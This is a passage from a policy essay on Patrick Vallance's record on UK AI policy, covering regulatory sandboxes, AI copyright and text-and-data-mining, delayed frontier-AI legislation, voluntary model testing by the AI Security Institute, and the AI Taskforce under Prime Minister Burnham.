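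Those need new powers. The King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for legislation, promised sandboxing powers across the economy through a Regulating for Growth Bill, as Privacy Laws & Business reported in *New regulatory sandbox powers*. In September 2026 HM Treasury said in *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* that the powers would be ready to use the following year. On that timetable, the sandbox Vallance wanted by September 2023 will arrive more than three years late.

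The six-month target was probably never realistic, because a regulator can relax its own rules but usually can't set aside an Act of Parliament. The review said near the beginning that some of its proposals might need legislation, but didn't repeat this when it set the target.

The same Bill addresses his complaint about incentives. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, it would strengthen regulators' duty to consider growth without weakening core objectives such as safety. The government was also planning another sandbox in October 2026, for AI agents that defend computer systems, though HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) described only "scoping" work.

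### Free to train, but not to copy

Developers must copy enormous numbers of texts, images and recordings to train generative AI on them. British copyright law has an exception for text and data mining (TDM), the computer analysis of large amounts of material, but it covers only non-commercial research, as the Intellectual Property Office's *Exceptions to copyright* (2014) sets out. In 2022 the government proposed extending the exception to any purpose, then backed away early in 2023 after the creative industries objected.

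A few weeks later Vallance recommended that the government work with both industries to find ways to allow TDM "for any purpose", including on publicly available copyrighted material. Copyright would still apply to what the models produced. A company could therefore copy a novel to train a model without asking the novelist, but the novelist could take action if the model reproduced passages from the book. Vallance argued that restricting training data would put Britain at a disadvantage and hold back its AI companies.

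He also wanted protections for creators, including a code of practice and a requirement to label images that AI had generated or helped to make. He wanted the Intellectual Property Office to explain to AI firms what the law required, gather intelligence on systematic infringement and encourage tools that help owners enforce their rights. He supported watermarking, which usually means hiding a signal in AI output so that software can recognise it later. In May he told MPs that he hoped something similar would show which data a model had taken in, but that the technology was not ready.

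Creators object that this would take away their right to refuse, and therefore their ability to charge, because a novelist can sell a licence to train on a book only if the AI company needs one. Protecting outputs does not replace that income, because a model trained on thousands of novels can produce competing work without repeating a sentence from any of them. Copying is also difficult to prove when only the company knows what its model was trained on.

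In his petition *Protect creators' rights*, Edward Phelan asked for a legal duty on AI developers to disclose the copyright works they use, which he said creators needed to enforce their rights, negotiate licences and get fair payment. The petition had more than 10,000 signatures by August 2026. Famous musicians led the public campaign, but the MP Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons committee on culture and digital policy, told the authors' society ALCS that she was struck by the "depth and breadth" of creators' concerns (*If authors can't make a living, we will all be poorer*, ALCS, 2026).

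When Crouch asked him about the creative industries, Vallance compared AI training with human influence. He said that the pictures people see and the music they hear affect what they paint or compose, and that this "does not mean you have copied something". The difficulty with AI, in his view, was deciding what counted as influence and what counted as copying.

The comparison is partly fair. Copyright has never stopped composers from learning from other people's songs, and it would be odd to forbid a model from using the general features of a style that any musician may use. But developers copy songs before training begins, whereas a musician doesn't copy a song by listening to it. A person also learns from and produces a limited number of works, so one musician's influence on another rarely threatens anyone's living. Vallance offered the comparison to introduce the question and did not claim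 that it settled the matter.

He then told the committee that being able to track data inputs "would be useful" for distinguishing influence from copying. This is in tension with his worry about over-regulating inputs. If copyright applies only to outputs, creators need to know what the inputs were, and a company has little reason to tell them unless the law requires it.

### From the code of practice to the consultation

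The government said it accepted Vallance's advice on copyright but promised something different. It asked the Intellectual Property Office to write a code of practice by summer 2023 with a group of AI firms and rights holders. A firm that signed up could expect rights holders to offer it "a reasonable licence". Firms need licences only when they need permission, whereas Vallance had wanted to find ways for them to mine copyrighted material for any purpose. The government warned that it might legislate if the two sides failed to agree.

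In February 2024, in its response to the consultation on its AI white paper, the government said the group would not be able to agree an effective voluntary code. Rights holders believed that the law already required permission and had little reason to give that up. AI firms that could train their models in another country had no strong incentive to pay. The threat of legislation didn't help much, since neither side knew which of them a new law would favour.

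Labour won the election that July, and in December its government opened a new consultation. The government's preferred option would let AI companies train on copyright works unless the owners had opted out. This would let creators refuse, which the 2023 review had not. But each creator would have to find out how to opt out and rely on every developer to respect that choice.

Vallance, by then science minister, defended the consultation in the Lords on 16 January 2025, during a debate on the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. The Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones said ministers had "stacked the cards" in the consultation, and promised to fight any exception that made creators opt out. He argued that the creative industries needed to benefit when companies used their work to train models. Baroness Stowell, a Conservative, also welcomed the plan except for its recommendation on copyright.

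Vallance answered with three principles, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). Copyright owners should have control, companies should have access to data to develop models in Britain "rather than elsewhere in the world", and there must be transparency. On transparency he asked, "how can you work out the input from the output?", which was close to what he had told MPs in 2023. The emphasis on owners' control over training was new, but he was speaking for the government, so it doesn't show that he had changed his mind.

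Copyright owners' control over their work conflicts with AI developers' access to it whenever an owner wants to refuse. An opt-out lets developers use the work unless the owner objects, while a licence requires the owner's permission first. Vallance didn't say whether control or access should take priority, though he told peers that "getting this right will be important for the country" and invited them to a meeting about it the following week.

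A court case gives some support to his concern about companies going elsewhere. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI, the maker of an image generator. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain. The High Court rejected its remaining copyright claim in 2025, and Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, as Pinsent Masons explained in *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. Strict British rules on training may therefore send the work abroad without getting British photographers paid. One answer is to put duties on any company that sells a model in Britain, wherever the model was trained.

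Peers led by the crossbencher Baroness Kidron tried something like this in 2025, repeatedly amending the Data (Use and Access) Bill to make AI companies disclose the works they had used. The Commons rejected the amendments, and the Act that passed in June instead required the government to publish a report on copyright and AI.

### No exception and no new rules

The report came out in March 2026, and on 18 March the government announced that the opt-out was no longer its preferred option. IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026) described this as a retreat after opposition from Paul McCartney and Elton John. Vallance was still science minister, and the government had now dropped both the broad exception he recommended in 2023 and the narrower one he defended in 2025.

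The government chose nothing in their place. Replying to Phelan's petition on 27 August 2026, it said it would not change copyright law unless it was confident the changes were workable and would support the creative industries, the AI sector and the wider economy. It was still considering whether to make companies disclose their training data, and was reviewing how creators could control the use of their work online. In the meantime the existing law applies, and its exception covers only non-commercial research.

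This is better for creators than the exception Vallance proposed, but it leaves them without the disclosure they need to enforce their rights. AI companies, meanwhile, have no exception. Vallance had asked above all for "a clear policy position" and had told the government to reach one rapidly.

The break-up of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in July 2026 added to the confusion. The new business and science department answered the petition, yet in October Dinenage had to write to the culture department to ask which minister was in charge of AI and copyright. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she also asked when the government would hold the consultation it had planned for that summer on digital replicas, which are AI imitations of a person's voice or appearance. She asked whether the government had set up the taskforce meant to develop proposals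 for the labels Vallance recommended in 2023, and whether the taskforce's interim report would still come out that autumn.

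## Laws for the most powerful AI models: his record as minister and Taskforce chair

From January to July 2025, Vallance repeatedly assured the House of Lords that the government would legislate for the most powerful AI models, meaning the few most capable general-purpose systems. Labour had promised this in its 2024 manifesto, before he became a minister. By December 2026 there was still no bill, and he had left his ministerial job to chair the AI Taskforce.

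He repeated the promise on 16 January 2025 while answering questions about the AI Opportunities Action Plan. Matt Clifford, the entrepreneur who had helped with the 2023 review, wrote the plan, and the government accepted all 50 of his recommendations. They mostly concern growth, and cover computing power, public data, training and start-ups' access to government contracts. According to Parallel Parliament, Vallance told peers that two new supercomputers, in Cambridge and Bristol, would raise Britain's AI computing capacity about thirtyfold that year.

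He was more cautious about electricity, which he called "a big and difficult problem". The government chose Culham in Oxfordshire as its first site for new data centres because it already had about 100 megawatts available, but he told peers in a later debate that it would need closer to 500, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025).

### Regulators, assurance and binding requirements

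Vallance wanted existing regulators to deal with most AI, each in its own field, as he had recommended in 2023. The government gave them money to improve their knowledge of AI and share it through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum.

He also wanted Britain to develop an assurance industry of firms that check whether an AI product works as its seller claims and whether it is biased. In June 2026 the government launched a group with BCS, the professional body for computing, to help build trust in AI (Computer Weekly, *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium*, 2026). Assurance helps customers who can refuse to buy an unchecked product more than it helps a job applicant rejected by a program, because the applicant didn't buy the program and may not know that the employer used one.

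He promised "binding requirements" on the developers of the most powerful models. He said these would build on the AI safety summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul and would strengthen the AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) a month later. He didn't tell peers whether developers would have to test their models, publish the results, or get permission before a release.

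### The consultation promised for 2025

On 10 February Vallance told the Conservative peer Lord Holmes that the government was developing proposals for a law. On 29 April he said the government would launch a consultation "later this year" covering the newest models, including "advanced general intelligence and superintelligence, as it arrives". General intelligence usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He was therefore promising to consult on how to govern systems that did not yet exist, which is unusually early for a government.

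He soon became less definite about the date. On 5 June he said the government would "hope to launch a public consultation before the end of the year". According to Parallel Parliament, he said in a written answer on 23 June that the consultation would come "in due course", and in another on 2 July he went back to "later this year".

On 14 July, Vallance answered another question about whether existing rules were good enough for advanced AI and, if not, what new institutions the government was considering. In his answer, which Parallel Parliament also published, he wrote that expert regulators were best placed to regulate most AI. He mentioned neither a bill nor a consultation.

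A week later, on 21 July, he defended the delay in an exchange with peers published by Parallel Parliament. "It would be very wrong to try to rush this," he said. When the Labour peer Viscount Stansgate asked whether Parliament would be able to examine a draft bill, Vallance said the consultation itself was still "in the process of being developed".

Wanting to get a law right is a good reason to consult before writing it, but a weaker reason to delay the consultation, because consulting is how a government finds out what developers, researchers and the public think the law should contain.

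Other ministers then took over answering the questions. On 17 November 2025 one of them told Holmes, "I cannot confirm the timing of any such Bill", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025). The King's Speech of May 2026 included no AI bill. When peers debated the subject on 4 June 2026, Labour's Baroness Alexander was still asking when the consultation would begin, and the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones called the promise "a manifesto commitment abandoned without explanation", according to Westminster Brief.

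Near the end of that debate, a Conservative peer asked the minister to explain the change. She replied that AI has many uses and that regulators understand their own sectors. Vallance had said much the same throughout 2025, but had added that the most powerful models needed something more. Her answer explained why the government regulates most AI at the point of use, but not what had happened to the exception for the most powerful models.

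### One law for all of AI

Holmes wanted a much broader law than the one Vallance had promised. He argued that people encounter AI when they apply for jobs, claim benefits or go to school, and that they should have the same basic protections wherever they encounter it. His best example was young people who miss job shortlists because a program has rejected them. They don't know this, and could do little about it if they did.

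He proposed putting a set of principles into law, making a person in each business responsible for AI, and labelling AI output. In January 2025 he had also asked for a small AI authority that could work across sectors. Vallance's reply that day was about delivering the action plan.

In June 2026 Holmes asked what happens in a field with no competent regulator. The minister said that consistency is not always the most important aim, because regulators have different duties. That is a reasonable defence of different rules for energy and medicine, but it doesn't help people in a field where nobody enforces any rules.

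The Conservative Lord Harper suggested a short law that would make existing regulators follow common principles. He wanted to avoid a repeat of the Online Safety Act, which took years. Another Conservative opposed new rules because large companies can afford compliance departments and small ones can't. That is a good argument against giving every small firm more paperwork, but it has less force against a law confined to the most powerful models, because the few companies that can build them are rich.

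Lord Vaizey, a former Conservative minister, thought legislation was "the last thing we need". He said the coalition government had made quick progress putting public services online until departments got the powers back and made sure nothing worked. He asked for a central team to push the action plan through.

Vallance thanked Vaizey and said this was "the same sort of problem" as the Vaccine Taskforce. Vaizey's experience is a good reason to put somebody in charge of getting AI into hospitals and tax offices, but it has little bearing on whether an American company should have to test a model before releasing it.

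### Testing by agreement or by law

On 21 July 2025, Viscount Colville, a crossbench peer, asked Vallance whether cases of AI companies breaking their testing promises strengthened the argument for putting testing into law. He said that Google and other companies had promised at Bletchley not to release their most advanced models without a safety card, a document explaining how the model was tested and who tested it. Google had nevertheless released Gemini 2.5 that March without one.

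Colville got some details slightly wrong. The companies signed their main commitments at Seoul in 2024, and Google did publish a model card for Gemini 2.5, some weeks after the release. A missing card doesn't prove that a company skipped the tests, but for those weeks outsiders couldn't check whether Google had run them, and Google faced no legal penalty for being late.

Vallance agreed that safety was very important. He said AISI brought in companies' models, looked for weaknesses and helped the companies fix them. He did not say whether testing should be compulsory.

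The voluntary approach has produced results. In June 2026 the minister told peers that Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards because of what AISI found. The crossbencher Lord Tarassenko said AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing. No British law required Anthropic to provide it. Companies may also be more open with testers who are trying to help than with inspectors who can fine them.

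However, a company that gives AISI access to its models can also withdraw it, and AISI can't stop a release. On 18 November 2026, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in British rules in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). These included the lack of a legal power to get access to models, of compulsory incident reporting and of a "power to stop".

Tarassenko worried about the government as well as the companies. A future prime minister with little interest in AI safety could close AISI overnight, so he wanted Parliament to make it an independent body by law. A law giving AISI the right to see the most powerful models before release would keep most of what Vallance valued, because AISI's staff could still help companies fix problems.

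### Had he changed his mind since 2023?

In May 2023 Vallance told MPs that he would not regulate the advance of AI. Binding requirements on developers seem to contradict this, because they would apply to a model before anyone used it.

Whether they really do depends on what the requirements are. A company that has to test its model and report accidents can still build a more powerful one next year. A limit on how capable a model may be, or a ban on training one, would regulate the advance of the technology by any reading. Vallance never told peers what the government had in mind, so it is impossible to say which kind of requirement its policy involved.

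He may also have changed his mind. In 2023 he thought that models doing unexpected things might be a longer-term problem, and the models improved quickly over the next two years. In January 2025 he justified the promised requirements by saying that some AI "relates to fast-evolving technology", but he didn't say that his view had changed.

The most likely explanation is that he was presenting his party's policy, as ministers must. He had to do something similar with the Computer Misuse Act, which makes it a crime to get into a computer system without permission. Security researchers complain that the Act can catch them too. Vallance's 2023 review had made recommendations on this problem, which the previous government accepted. When Holmes proposed amendments to give researchers a legal defence, Vallance mentioned his review but asked Holmes to withdraw them. He said criminals might exploit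 the defence and the Home Office needed more time. He was presenting the Home Office's position on a problem he had himself advised the government about, though his caution may have been justified.

### Resignation and the AI Taskforce

Vallance resigned as science minister on 20 July 2026, "for personal reasons". Times Higher Education's *Patrick Vallance quits as science minister* (2026) reported that there were already rumours that Andy Burnham, the new Prime Minister, would abolish the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Burnham did abolish it, moving science to an enlarged business department and AI policy to the centre of government. Saran's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* (2026) reported that by 22 July peers were asking an urgent question about what the break-up meant for AI and science funding.

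Two days later Burnham appointed Vallance to chair the AI Taskforce, which is responsible for AI strategy and for getting the public sector to use AI. It is part of the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, and closely resembles the central team that Vaizey had asked for 18 months earlier.

It is less clear who runs the Taskforce. Vallance reports directly to the Prime Minister, but the Cabinet Office announced that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, would "lead the Taskforce" and attend Cabinet, and that the unit would report to Narayan and to Antonia Romeo, the head of the civil service. In August the government also appointed a senior official, Ollie Ilott, to lead it, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

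A chair, a minister and an official can divide the work sensibly, with Vallance securing access to people and settling arguments while Ilott manages the staff. But Vallance's own note on the Vaccine Taskforce began with one person being accountable for everything. If AI fails to improve the health service, any of the three could fairly blame the other two. Vallance also chairs the project to develop the area between Oxford and Cambridge.

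AISI moved into the same office that July. The announcement made the office responsible for AISI but did not put AISI under the Taskforce. In September the government appointed Jade Leung as AISI's vice-chair and the Taskforce's security adviser, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Her joint role should help if the Taskforce wants a hospital to adopt a model that AISI thinks is unsafe. AISI stayed intact when its department was broken up, but the speed of the move supports Tarassenko's point that a prime minister can easily rearrange it.

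By December the Taskforce had done little publicly under its own name. On 12 October it was Narayan who told MPs, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), that the government would use the most advanced AI in its cyber defences and set up a specialist team for serious incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The next day MPs questioned AISI's director and the top official at the Cabinet Office about AI safety. Vallance was not on the witness list for the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). The Taskforce may have done much of the work behind these announcements, but people outside government can't easily tell.

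### Narayan's case against a bill

Narayan gave MPs and journalists rather different impressions of how likely a new law was. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business and science committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". At Labour's conference soon afterwards, he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

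Narayan argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the electricity and data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to develop an advanced language model there. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, put this to John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, who said Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer may train a model on its own material or on material it has licensed. If it copies other people's work without permission, the owners can sue, but the developer has probably not committed a crime.

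Copyright is also an odd thing to rely on for safety, because Vallance had recommended relaxing it in 2023 and the government had spent more than a year trying to do so. A ban on building superintelligence in Britain would not stop an American company from training a model in Texas and selling it to British customers.

### Burnham's call for human control

Burnham began by looking for an international agreement. According to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*, he told the United Nations in September 2026 that Britain could be an "honest broker" for global AI standards, hours after President Trump told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in superintelligence. But as of 22 September, Britain had not signed a Finnish-led declaration calling for AI to remain under human control, according to Wingate's *Burnham urged to back international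 call for tougher AI rules* (2026).

On 30 November Burnham went much further. He told MPs that the attackers who had hit the Department for Work and Pensions' computer systems three days earlier had used AI tools (Liaison Committee, *Evidence from the Prime Minister*, 2026). He then read out part of a letter from AISI, which Byrne reproduced in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). AISI told him that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. It believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. It also said that current safety methods had "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

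Burnham concluded that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He wanted countries to agree that people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and that independent experts must be able to check developers' work. He also wanted developers to keep powerful models away from people who would misuse them. He hopes to turn these proposals into a "Manchester Compact" while Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) mentions neither Vallance nor the Taskforce.

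Vallance seems to have said very little about AI in public since July. In the statement announcing his appointment, he called AI's potential to improve public services, growth and people's lives "immense" and said he intended to "make sure we deliver on it", but he didn't mention risk.

Vallance was welcoming a job that is mainly about growth and public services, and Burnham was just as positive about AI in the same announcement, so this should not be read as a disagreement between them. Four months later, Burnham was responding to new warnings from AISI and the AI companies. He also asked for an international position on AI, as Vallance had in 2023. But three of Burnham's four principles concern what developers do, so he is closer to the binding requirements Vallance had promised the Lords than to the advice Vallance gave as an independent expert.

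For now Burnham is asking companies to co-operate. When MPs asked about an AI bill, he indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Ten days earlier the government had answered a parliamentary committee's call for a comprehensive AI law by stressing the role of existing regulators. Burnham accepted that some safeguards might have to start before the G20 summit in November 2027, but the government has set no timetable for a bill. If it waits for the summit, Britain is unlikely to have a law on the most powerful models before 2028, four years after Labour promised one.
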